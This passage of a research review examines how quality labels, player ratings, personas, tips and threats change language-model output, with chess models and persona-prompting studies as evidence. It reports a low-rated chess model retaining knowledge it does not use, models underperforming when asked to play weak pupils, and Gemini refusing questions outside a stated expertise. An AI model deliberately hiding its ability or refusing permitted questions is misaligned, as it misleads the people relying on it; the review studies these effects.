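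Labels could also have a drawback. If the source is always given, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the text, so the model may do worse than an ordinary one when the label is missing and the prompt is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi et al., 2025) makes such effects measurable by training models on text from 32 artificial grammars, formed by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. A full label identifies the grammar exactly, a label for three levels leaves four possibilities, and a label for one level leaves 16. With no label, the model has to infer the grammar from the text alone, just as a language model infers the quality of an unlabelled page.

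### Labelling or deleting in 2026

As with the robots' advantage labels, keeping the worse examples can help only if the model learns something useful from them.

*Introspective X Training* (2026) gives the most direct recent comparison. Its training data are labelled with tokens for several quality tiers, and the experiment restricts the data to the top tier, the top two or the top three. Every version keeps the tokens, so the versions differ only in whether they include the lower-quality text. Including it consistently improved performance, and the gap widened with more computation. One likely reason is that there is little excellent text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. The same shortage of data probably hurt the filtered Atari policies.

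The paper also reports that conditioning on any quality token except "low" beat no conditioning. If this compares different prompts to the same model, it supports including such a token in the prompt, but not necessarily because the token selects better text. A request for middling quality should produce roughly average text, so it shouldn't beat an unlabelled prompt by much. Part of the gain may come from giving the model the format it saw in training.

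Bad text may also do less harm than developers once assumed, even without labels. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trains models on loosely filtered web data and describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient". If a model can learn from mixed text without much damage, keeping that text makes sense even without labels. An experiment that compares labelling with deletion therefore needs a third model, trained on all the data without labels, to show how much of the benefit comes from the labels.

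Developers now also use quality scores to decide which text a model trains on and how often. For the Laguna models, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing 25.8% of web samples and ranking the rest by a continuous score, which determines their chance of inclusion. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small models, sets minimum scores that rise from stage to stage. Mathematical text had to score above 3.7 in the first stage and above 4.25 in the last. When scores serve only this purpose, they never appear in the training text, so the model has no quality token that a user could request, and a prompt can rely only on clues in the text itself.

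Deleting bad text is still better than labelling it when the aim is to keep a model from learning something at all. *Introspective X Training* makes this exception, and labelled bad text stays available to anyone who requests it. As a partial remedy for Quark, Lu and colleagues proposed erasing the tokens for the worst groups before releasing a model.

Both approaches need accurate labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering is highly sensitive to labelling errors, and that adding artificial errors made it substantially worse. Training with quality labels should suffer similarly. If a tenth of the text marked good is bad, a model that has learned the label exactly will produce bad text a tenth of the time when asked for good text.

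### Why a tag is a cleaner signal than a sentence

The earlier example of experts and novices gives a rough idea of how much a label's reliability matters. With 30% experts, a claim of expertise raised accuracy from 62% to 68.5%. Suppose the training data instead had a tag on 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. A correct answer would then be 19 times as likely to have the tag as a wrong one, and requesting the tag would raise accuracy from 62% to about 97%.

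That calculation assumes that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can nearly do this for toxicity, where the evidence is in the words themselves, and the tags reduced unwanted text by a factor of ten or more. The tag was also good on contest problems, but the model often couldn't distinguish a correct program from an almost correct one. Most of the successful experiments with labels involve easier tasks like toxicity. They show that a model can select for tone or content, but not that it can select for skill.

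A dedicated tag has other advantages over ordinary words such as "you are an expert". The tag appears in a fixed place, has no other meaning, and describes the text it is attached to. One program or set of tests assigns it by the same rule throughout the training data. The phrase "you are an expert" also appears in job advertisements, fiction and flattery, where it has little to do with the quality of the text that follows. Player ratings in chess records share some of the tag's advantages, although they describe the player and not the move.

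## Chess models, where skill can be measured

Chess is the most direct way to test the claim that a model infers a level of quality from context and continues at that level. Players have ratings and engines can grade moves, so an experimenter can compare the skill shown earlier in a game with the quality of the model's next move.

An *Elo rating* expresses a player's strength relative to other players. If draws count as half a win, a player rated R can expect this score against an opponent rated R_opp:

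E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) puts experts above 2000 and grandmasters above 2500. Ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable. Most of the models below learned from the public archive of Lichess, a free chess website with its own ratings.

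Stockfish, the engine in most of these experiments, searches possible continuations and estimates each side's chance of winning. A move that greatly lowers the player's chance of winning is a *blunder*. Stockfish can also be weakened for use as an opponent, and its lowest setting, level 0, plays at a rating of about 1300.

### A skill estimate learned from moves alone

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the text of the moves one character at a time, without ratings, rules or a picture of the board. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

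Karvonen then used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to look for an estimate of the players' skill. The probe used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained network, so training added about 21 percentage points.

The 90.5% figure overstates how precise the estimate is, because the test leaves out players with mid-range ratings. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor guess was rarely far off.

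Still, the model learned to estimate a player's rating without being given one, because the estimate helps it predict the next move. The rating is the latent quality in the expert-prompt formula, and here its true value is known. The probe shows only that the estimate exists, so Karvonen had to change the estimate to find out whether it affects play.

### Adding and subtracting skill

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and called the difference a *skill vector*. Adding it should make the model continue a game as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it as if they were weaker.

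Each version of the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with draws counted as half a win.

| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
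| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector to the larger model raised its score by less than 3 points, while subtracting it lowered the score by 58. Karvonen suggests that there was little room to improve, because the average rating in the training games was 1690. By the Elo formula, a score of 69.6% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1440. A model that continues an average training game is therefore imitating players better than itself.

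The drops in performance are weaker evidence than the gains, because disturbing a network's activations is much more likely to worsen its play by accident than to improve it. Karvonen kept the vectors small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal, which rules out severe damage, but he reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size.

### Weak players or unfamiliar positions?

The random openings lowered the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, equivalent to losing about 420 rating points. The model must have played worse, because lopsided positions can't explain the drop by themselves. If the random moves favour neither side on average, they should pull the stronger player's score towards 50%, not far below it.

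Karvonen proposes that the model treats random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game accordingly. Consistent with this, his skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The rival explanation is that the model had seen few positions like these in training, so it couldn't play them well.

The probe result does little to distinguish between the two explanations. The probe has only two outputs, "weak" and "strong", and it was trained on games between people, where weak players presumably reach strange positions more often. It might therefore classify any strange position as weak, whether or not an estimate of skill caused the bad moves.

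The win rate with the vector added is better evidence. The same vector is added in every position, so it can't supply good moves where the model lacks the ability to find them. It raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering about half the loss, so the model must already have been able to find many of the better moves. The vector did little from the normal start, so it isn't a general aid to good play.

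Even with the vector, the model's win rate stayed 26 points below normal, and the unfamiliarity of the positions may explain some of that gap. The vector could also be correcting for unfamiliarity. If weak players' games contain more unusual positions, the difference between the two averages points partly from unusual positions towards ordinary ones, and adding it might cancel a disturbance that has nothing to do with skill.

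In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested another model, Allie, on games made up entirely of random moves. Its first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, or 96.6% when its king was in check. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the model loses track of the board in unfamiliar positions, but it does not show that the legal moves were good.

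A cleaner test would keep the position fixed. Karvonen's model takes only the moves as input, so an experimenter could reach the same position through sensible moves or through clumsy ones, such as moving pieces out and back. Any difference in the next move would then come from the history. Without such a test, inferred weakness seems the likelier cause of much of the fall, but how much is uncertain.

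### Giving the model a rating

Allie receives the players' ratings directly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained it on 91 million Lichess games, each with the two ratings in front of the moves. A separate token for every possible rating would have left too few examples of each, and would not have told the model that 1500 is close to 1505. They therefore gave it one learned vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and mixed the two for everything in between:

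e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1500, for example, is represented as a mix of 60% weak and 40% strong. This makes the rating a scale, much like the requested return in a Decision Transformer.

Several versions of Allie played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version was given its opponent's rating as its own and sampled its moves without searching ahead. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100 and stayed roughly level with its opponents up to about 2100, so the requested rating worked over a range of about 1,000 points. Against players rated 2500, it performed at only 2136.

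Requesting a higher rating would not have helped much. A version that always requested 2500 and always played its most probable move performed at 2260 against the strongest group. A shortage of strong games is not the obvious cause, since the developers had balanced the archive across ratings. Adding a search through possible continuations, with more search where a person would think longer, raised the performance to 2528. A single pass through this network apparently could not replace the calculation that strong players do, and a request can only bring out ability that the model has.

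### Playing above the training data

Allie played worse than the best players in its training data, but a model can also play better than everyone it learned from. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025), for example, states the common but mistaken assumption that a model trained on move records can't be more skilful than whoever produced them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that has learned its training data exactly can't, under ordinary sampling, earn a higher average reward than the best player in that data. The proof assumes an idealised setting where every player contributes equally in every position. The model then chooses each move as often as the players did on average, so its average reward is the average of theirs.

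The limit disappears when the program samples at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes the most probable moves more probable. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of 12 bad moves 5% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and close to 0 it nearly always does, because the best move is more common than any single mistake.

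To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three models on Lichess games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included moves and results but not ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at about 1500, which put the first some 500 points above the best players in its data. The third did not outperform the players in its data. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity, since low-temperature sampling acts like a vote among the players and removes only the errors they don't share.

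A vote can also entrench a popular mistake. In the earlier example, most players preferred the weaker pawn push, so a low temperature would eliminate the knight sacrifice even if the model were conditioned on a win.

Prompting for skill produced none of the gain in these experiments, so a comparison between an expert prompt and a plain one has to use the same temperature for both.

### What a low-rated model still represents

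A model asked to play like a beginner might lack the information needed for a better move, or it might have that information and not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated these two possibilities with Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves from a board position and the players' ratings.

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. This vector affects *attention*, the step in which the network combines information from different parts of its input. Maia-2 receives the rating as an explicit label and does not receive the earlier moves, from which it might otherwise infer skill. The experimenters could change only the rating while keeping the position and the network fixed.

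They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but chooses the best move at every rating above some threshold. For each position, a program determined which of 172 concepts applied. Most of the concepts were threats to a piece on a particular square, and others included forks, pins and control of open files.

A low rating does not appear to remove knowledge of these concepts. Probes for them were about 96% accurate at every rating, where guessing would give 50%, and accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point. Probes trained at the highest rating still reached about 93% at the lowest.

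This result is less surprising given the network's design, because the part of Maia-2 that first extracts features from the board never receives the rating, and the concepts are all facts about the current board. It was less clear whether the information remained in a form that could produce a good move.

Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of its parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough examples, using the best move as the target. They froze the rest of the network, so any information the retrained layers used was already present at the low rating.

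They also tried steering Maia-2 without retraining it. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features associated with each concept. They then amplified the features for the relevant concept or, as a control, random features. The table gives the share of new positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

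| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Random features | Relevant features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained layer almost closed the gap between low and high ratings. To check whether it had learned a special way to read the low-rated activations, Jiao and colleagues repeated the training with activations from the highest rating only. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%, so most of what the layer needed was available in much the same form at the lowest and highest ratings.

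These recoveries had some help, because each retrained layer came with a hint about what mattered in the position. For example, the layer for a threat to a particular square trained only on positions where the best move dealt with that threat, so it could learn to favour such moves. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original in every band but the lowest, which Jiao and colleagues see as evidence that training had not simply produced a stronger player. Steering used a similar hint, because the experimenters chose which concept to amplify and tuned the strength for each concept and rating.

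The experiment therefore shows that a model prompted with a low rating still has much of the information it needs for a better move, but not that a general instruction to concentrate would make the model use it. A higher rating is the one general instruction that does so in these positions, and the experimenters chose the positions on that basis.

Jiao and colleagues also warn that repairing play by retraining the output layer does not show that the problem originates there. Maia-2 uses the same output layer at every rating, and that layer does not take the rating as an input. The rating enters earlier, through attention, and changes the activations passed to the output layer. Retraining the output layer compensates for this change.

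The concepts also do not cover planning several moves ahead, so a low rating could still reduce that ability. Within those limits, the result supports the view that Karvonen's skill vector recovers ability the model had but wasn't using. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that weak play is deliberate concealment.

### Strength in plain words

Allie and Maia-2 have a dedicated input for ratings, whereas a user has to describe strength in words when writing a prompt. Two recent chess models that accept written prompts gave very different results.

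*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attached a text encoder to an existing chess network and trained the combination on Lichess games. The prompts came from templates filled in with facts about each game, often including the players' ratings. A prompt that mentioned a rating was therefore paired with moves by a player with that rating. After training, the model's move probabilities varied continuously with the rating in the prompt.

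In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) instead trained a chess model to follow descriptions of style, such as a request for solid, risk-free play. A language model wrote the descriptions from each game's moves and measured features, without access to the players' names or the result. The described players were all rated at least 2200.

Badanin's model played at 1794 on Stockfish's scale with no prompt. Asking it to play well, to "play badly on purpose" or to play like someone rated 800 made no measurable difference. The test used about 300 games for each of these prompts, so it could have missed a change of a few dozen points, but not a drop to 800. Badanin attributes the result to the training data, where no description accompanied weak play.

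Prompts that named bad habits did lower the rating. Telling the model to bring its queen out early and push random pawns reduced it to 1637, and telling it to move instantly and ignore every threat reduced it to 1605. The model had learned how those words relate to the choice of move. Similarly, the simulated robots did better when conditioned on a goal than on a return.

Badanin's model also responded to players' names after it was trained on games by 99 top players, with prompts to play like them. With the right name in the prompt, its first choice matched the player's real move 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.0% with another top player's name and 54.7% with no prompt. The right name made the model slightly more likely to choose that player's moves, but the match rate measures imitation rather than playing strength.

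General language models are trained on ordinary text that includes chess ratings, but the ratings aren't systematically linked to moves. Some of these models can play well. In the Allie study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct predicted human moves correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Allie. Carlini never tested whether his chess bot's grandmaster header made a difference.

*ChessGPT* (2023) comes closer to a test. It further trains a language model on chess games and writing about chess, then varies the rating stated in the prompt. The quality of the model's moves barely changed. The paper suggests that the model struggled to use the rating and had learned something like one average policy for all skill levels.

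Karvonen's probe suggests a possible reason. Once a game is under way, the moves reveal much about the players' strength, so a rating in the header adds less to the prediction of the next move. Training then does little to make the model use the header, much as a robot's situation can make its advantage label redundant. A stated rating should matter most at the start of a game, when there are no moves to judge strength by, but players of different strengths are also most likely to choose the same moves in the opening.

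## Prompts that state competence

The ChessGPT model played at about the same level whatever rating its prompt stated. The second of the three claims, that stated competence improves a model's output, is also in doubt for general assistants. Their developers nonetheless recommend such prompts. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's advice to assign a role, an Anthropic template that begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst" and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer".

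### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Basil and colleagues tested whether such prompts make answers more accurate. They used four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They asked the models the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get 65% of these right, and skilled non-experts with full web access get 34%. They also asked the models 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

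The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in" and named one of eight fields. Three other prompts described someone with little knowledge: a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Every model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, at a temperature of 1.

On GPQA, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when its field matched the question. All three low-knowledge personas made o4-mini less accurate, and the toddler persona also made GPT-4o less accurate. The only significant gain was with the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it could also be chance, since they made dozens of comparisons.

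On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave five of the six models no significant gain, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert personas helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8), while the toddler and layperson personas made it worse. Both effects match what the expert-prompt theory predicts. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary from the researchers' business school, adds that the toddler persona hurt consistently, while the layperson persona's effect varied by model.

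Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from the missing gains. The intervals above extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, so a real gain of 1 or 2 points could easily go undetected. The baseline also already had a system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The comparison was therefore between a claim of intelligence and a claim of expertise, and the phrase "who follows instructions directly" may have encouraged the models to play a toddler faithfully.

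Some of the harm from mismatched expert prompts came from refusals rather than wrong answers. When told it was an expert in some other field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question. Most refusals cited a lack of relevant expertise.

### Earlier results for and against

Earlier research gives some support to the idea that personas improve accuracy. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found that models did better when they impersonated an expert in the subject than when they impersonated an expert in something else. In a game of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, models told to be people of various ages also reproduced the way human exploration changes with age. But as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*, the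 study had no run without a persona, so the right expert may have helped or the wrong one may have hurt.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did include such a baseline. Its method sets up the role in a short exchange, then asks the question. On most of the twelve benchmarks, this beat both the question alone and the question followed by a request to think step by step. Kong and colleagues suggest that role-play triggers step-by-step reasoning, which is a different mechanism from selecting an expert's answers. A reasoning model such as o4-mini already writes out its reasoning, so it has less to gain from this effect.

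*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall improvement from adding a persona to the prompt. Some personas helped in some settings, but which ones helped was largely random.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers. Expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of persona. Tailoring the expert to each question, as in "an expert in Minoan civilization", brought a significant average gain, but using one fixed expert per task did not. The effects were small. Each step up in the persona's education added 0.7 points of accuracy, each step in specialisation added 0.8, and each step closer to the question's field added 0.2.

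They also gave models irrelevant personas, with just a name or a favourite colour. The worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points on some tasks. Picking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows how much a few meaningless words can change a score. An expert persona that adds less than a point is hard to distinguish from such noise in any single test.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The study combined an expert role with a request to think step by step and tested it on 20 models and seven benchmarks. The combined prompt beat the better of two plain prompts in about two-thirds of cases. However, the paper reports only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark, and it includes no significance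 tests. The best of several attempts will often beat a single baseline even if none of the attempts has a real effect.

Their largest gain also seems to come from a problem with the baseline. On a set of algebra questions with five options, the role raised the score of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, from 23% to 67%. Guessing would score about 20%, yet without a role the model solved over 85% of another set of maths word problems. The plain prompt probably led it to write answers that the scoring program misread. On a set of science questions, giving the model a role lowered its score from 85% to 51%.

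### Deeper answers, but not more correct ones

Tests on open-ended questions often find that personas change answers noticeably. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared the same small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions in eight categories. Another language model graded the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

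In their main example, matching expert personas raised the MT-Bench grade in five categories, including science (by 0.60) and reasoning (by 0.40), but lowered it by 0.65 in coding. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest. The table gives averages for five models. "Any persona" is the mean over all twelve personas, including a critic and a safety monitor, and "Matched" is the expert for the subject.

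| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | Any persona | Matched | MMLU, no persona | Any persona | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

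The matched expert did about as well as the average persona nearly everywhere, so the stated expertise seems to have mattered less than having any persona at all. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the two R1 models, which were trained on a larger reasoning model's worked solutions. They think the extra context led these models to reason for longer, whatever role it described.

They attribute the overall pattern to when a model learns each ability. They argue that personas strengthen what instruction training teaches, such as format and tone, and interfere with recalling facts from pretraining. This doesn't fit Mistral, whose grades fell in all eight categories, including writing. Failed recall may not explain the MMLU losses either. With a matched persona, Llama's score on the social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that couldn't recall the facts would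 still be expected to score 25% by guessing among the four options, so the persona probably stopped Llama from giving its answer in a form that the program could score.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded six qualities of each answer separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and another model graded each quality from 1 to 5. A simple prompt such as "You are an expert economist" raised the grade for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More elaborate personas, selected to suit each question, produced longer answers that had more depth (3.92) but less clarity (4.55). These elaborate personas scored slightly better than no persona on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation.

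Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and compared the answers with those to the same requests without the role. The role raised the grade for expert depth by 8 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4, 11 for Gemini and 18 to 20 for four Qwen models, but it did not raise Claude's grade. Whether answers with the role were graded as more correct depended on which company's model did the grading.

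In one of their examples, a user wants code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" to the request changed more than the tone of the answer. The model dealt with the shortage of positive cases and warned that the standard fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. But naming a profession also indicates what kind of answer the user wants, so it works partly like the goals given to the simulated robots.

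A cleaner test of stated competence keeps the profession and changes only the level. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ends a prompt with either "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist", and similarly for other kinds of writing. The "world-class" version won 61.2% of pairwise comparisons overall. It won 74.4% for essays and 60.8% for grant abstracts, but the results for translations and incident reports were compatible with no effect. So the stated level can matter in writing, where quality is partly a matter of style. Telling the model to make an effort, without claiming anything about the author's skill, also improved the writing in all four tasks.

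### Asking for poor work

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, low-knowledge personas, in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They explicitly told models to act as a school pupil who is weak at maths, listed the pupil's difficulties and asked for realistic mistakes. A matching prompt described a strong pupil who makes no mistakes. Each model answered 100 grade-school maths problems three times. The last column shows results after the model also reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the weak pupil better.

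| Model | No persona | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

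The asymmetry is larger here than in Basil and colleagues' results. Playing the strong pupil never changed a model's accuracy by more than 3 points, while playing the weak pupil lowered it by up to 29. But o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, stayed at 99% accuracy despite being told to make mistakes, although it did write differently as the weak pupil.

Before writing the long prompts, Senthil Kumar and colleagues tried single sentences that said only that the pupil was above or below average. The outputs were identical. At least on these easy problems, stating low competence did not change the outputs, but describing the mistakes and asking for them often did.

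Newer models can also have difficulty imitating incompetence. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, describes cases in which a model playing a primary school pupil starts solving problems with formal algebra. It attributes this to post-training that rewards correct and helpful answers.

Khan and colleagues' variations on their own prompt provide weaker evidence. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks, usually by less than 6%. They had picked the "expert" version because it scored well, so almost any change would tend to look worse. The poet role had a far larger effect on the algebra questions, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score from 79% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B's from 56% to 4%. Guessing would give 20%, so Gemma was presumably not choosing an option. The politician role scored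 slightly higher than the best expert role on both OpenAI models.

### Tips and threats

A promise of payment looks even more like a requested return than a persona does. If people in the training data do better work for more money, a large tip in the prompt might select for better answers. The idea spread on social media in late 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) included tips of $1 to $1,000 among its prompt variations, as well as the sentence "I won't tip by the way."

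Four of Basil's co-authors ran a larger test in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They gave five models GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with 25 trials per question. They offered tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, said the answer mattered for their career, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy or shut the model down.

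Of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, 5 were significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. All but one of those 15 were for the two Gemini models. Most effects were small. The shutdown threat was written as an e-mail, and it lowered accuracy because the Gemini models responded to the e-mail instead of the question.

The largest gain, close to 10 points on MMLU-Pro, came from a long story that offered Gemini 2.0 Flash a billion dollars and mentioned a mother with cancer. The story begins "You are an expert at academic questions". In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that improved with expert personas on MMLU-Pro, so the claim of expertise may have contributed more to the gain than the offer of money.

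Meincke and colleagues also report that scores on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35. Some of this must be chance. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of about 14 points, so changes that large will occur somewhere among hundreds of questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of politeness, likewise found that saying "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no good way to predict which.

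### Why experts add little and toddlers subtract

One explanation is that claiming expertise is weak evidence of having it, so the claim should hardly change the model's estimate of the writer's expertise. Admitting ignorance is stronger evidence, because people have less reason to fake it. The advantage of "world-class" over "skilled" suggests the claim carries some information about style, but it carries little about correctness.

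Another possible explanation is that the model already answers as well as it can, like the mixture of 95% experts in the invented example, where a claim of competence helped little and an error did much more harm. In Senthil Kumar and colleagues' table, the strong-pupil prompt raised the accuracy of the three least accurate models by 2 or 3 points and made no noticeable difference to the others. This fits the explanation, although models already scoring 97% or more had almost no room to improve. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results fit less well, because expert prompts tailored to the question helped larger models more, and larger models should already answer better without them.

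GPQA may also test knowledge that a prompt can't supply. If a model has never learned how a compound reacts, telling it that it is a world-class chemist won't help. Missing knowledge could explain why expert personas don't improve accuracy, but not why some personas lower it. It also can't explain the results on every question. If a model answers a four-option question correctly in 15 of 25 trials, when guessing would give about 6, it often reaches the answer, and a prompt that selected its better attempts should raise that number. Such gains are hard to see in averages over all questions, which include those that the model always or never gets right.

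The last explanation is that the model treats the persona as an instruction, not as evidence about who is writing. "Be a toddler" is then a request for childish answers, which the model gives, and "Be an expert" is a request for the correct answers it was already trying to give. The refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash look like attempts to stay in character. Claude's fall from 74% to 27% after reviewing its answers is even harder to explain as inference, since the review added pressure to comply but no new information about the pupil's ability. The poet's scores also fit this explanation.

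Ji and colleagues found that personas compete with other instructions, a further sign that personas act as instructions themselves. Each request also contained rules that a program could check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. In all eight models, adding a persona caused a drop of 17 to 30 percentage points in the share of prompts whose rules the model followed. Longer answers did not account for the drop.

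A model can follow a persona instruction only if it has learned how a toddler's answers differ from an expert's. The instruction explanation is therefore compatible with a model that can select by quality, and rules out only that the persona works by changing the model's estimate of the author. It is the best-supported explanation for low-knowledge personas, but the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right for expert personas. Every explanation except the knowledge limit predicts that toddler personas will have a larger effect than expert personas, so this asymmetry can't be used to choose among the explanations that predict it.

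Results on current models might also differ. The newest models Basil and colleagues tested date from 2025. Ji and colleagues tested newer ones but had to use a grading model to judge correctness.

### How to separate instruction from evidence

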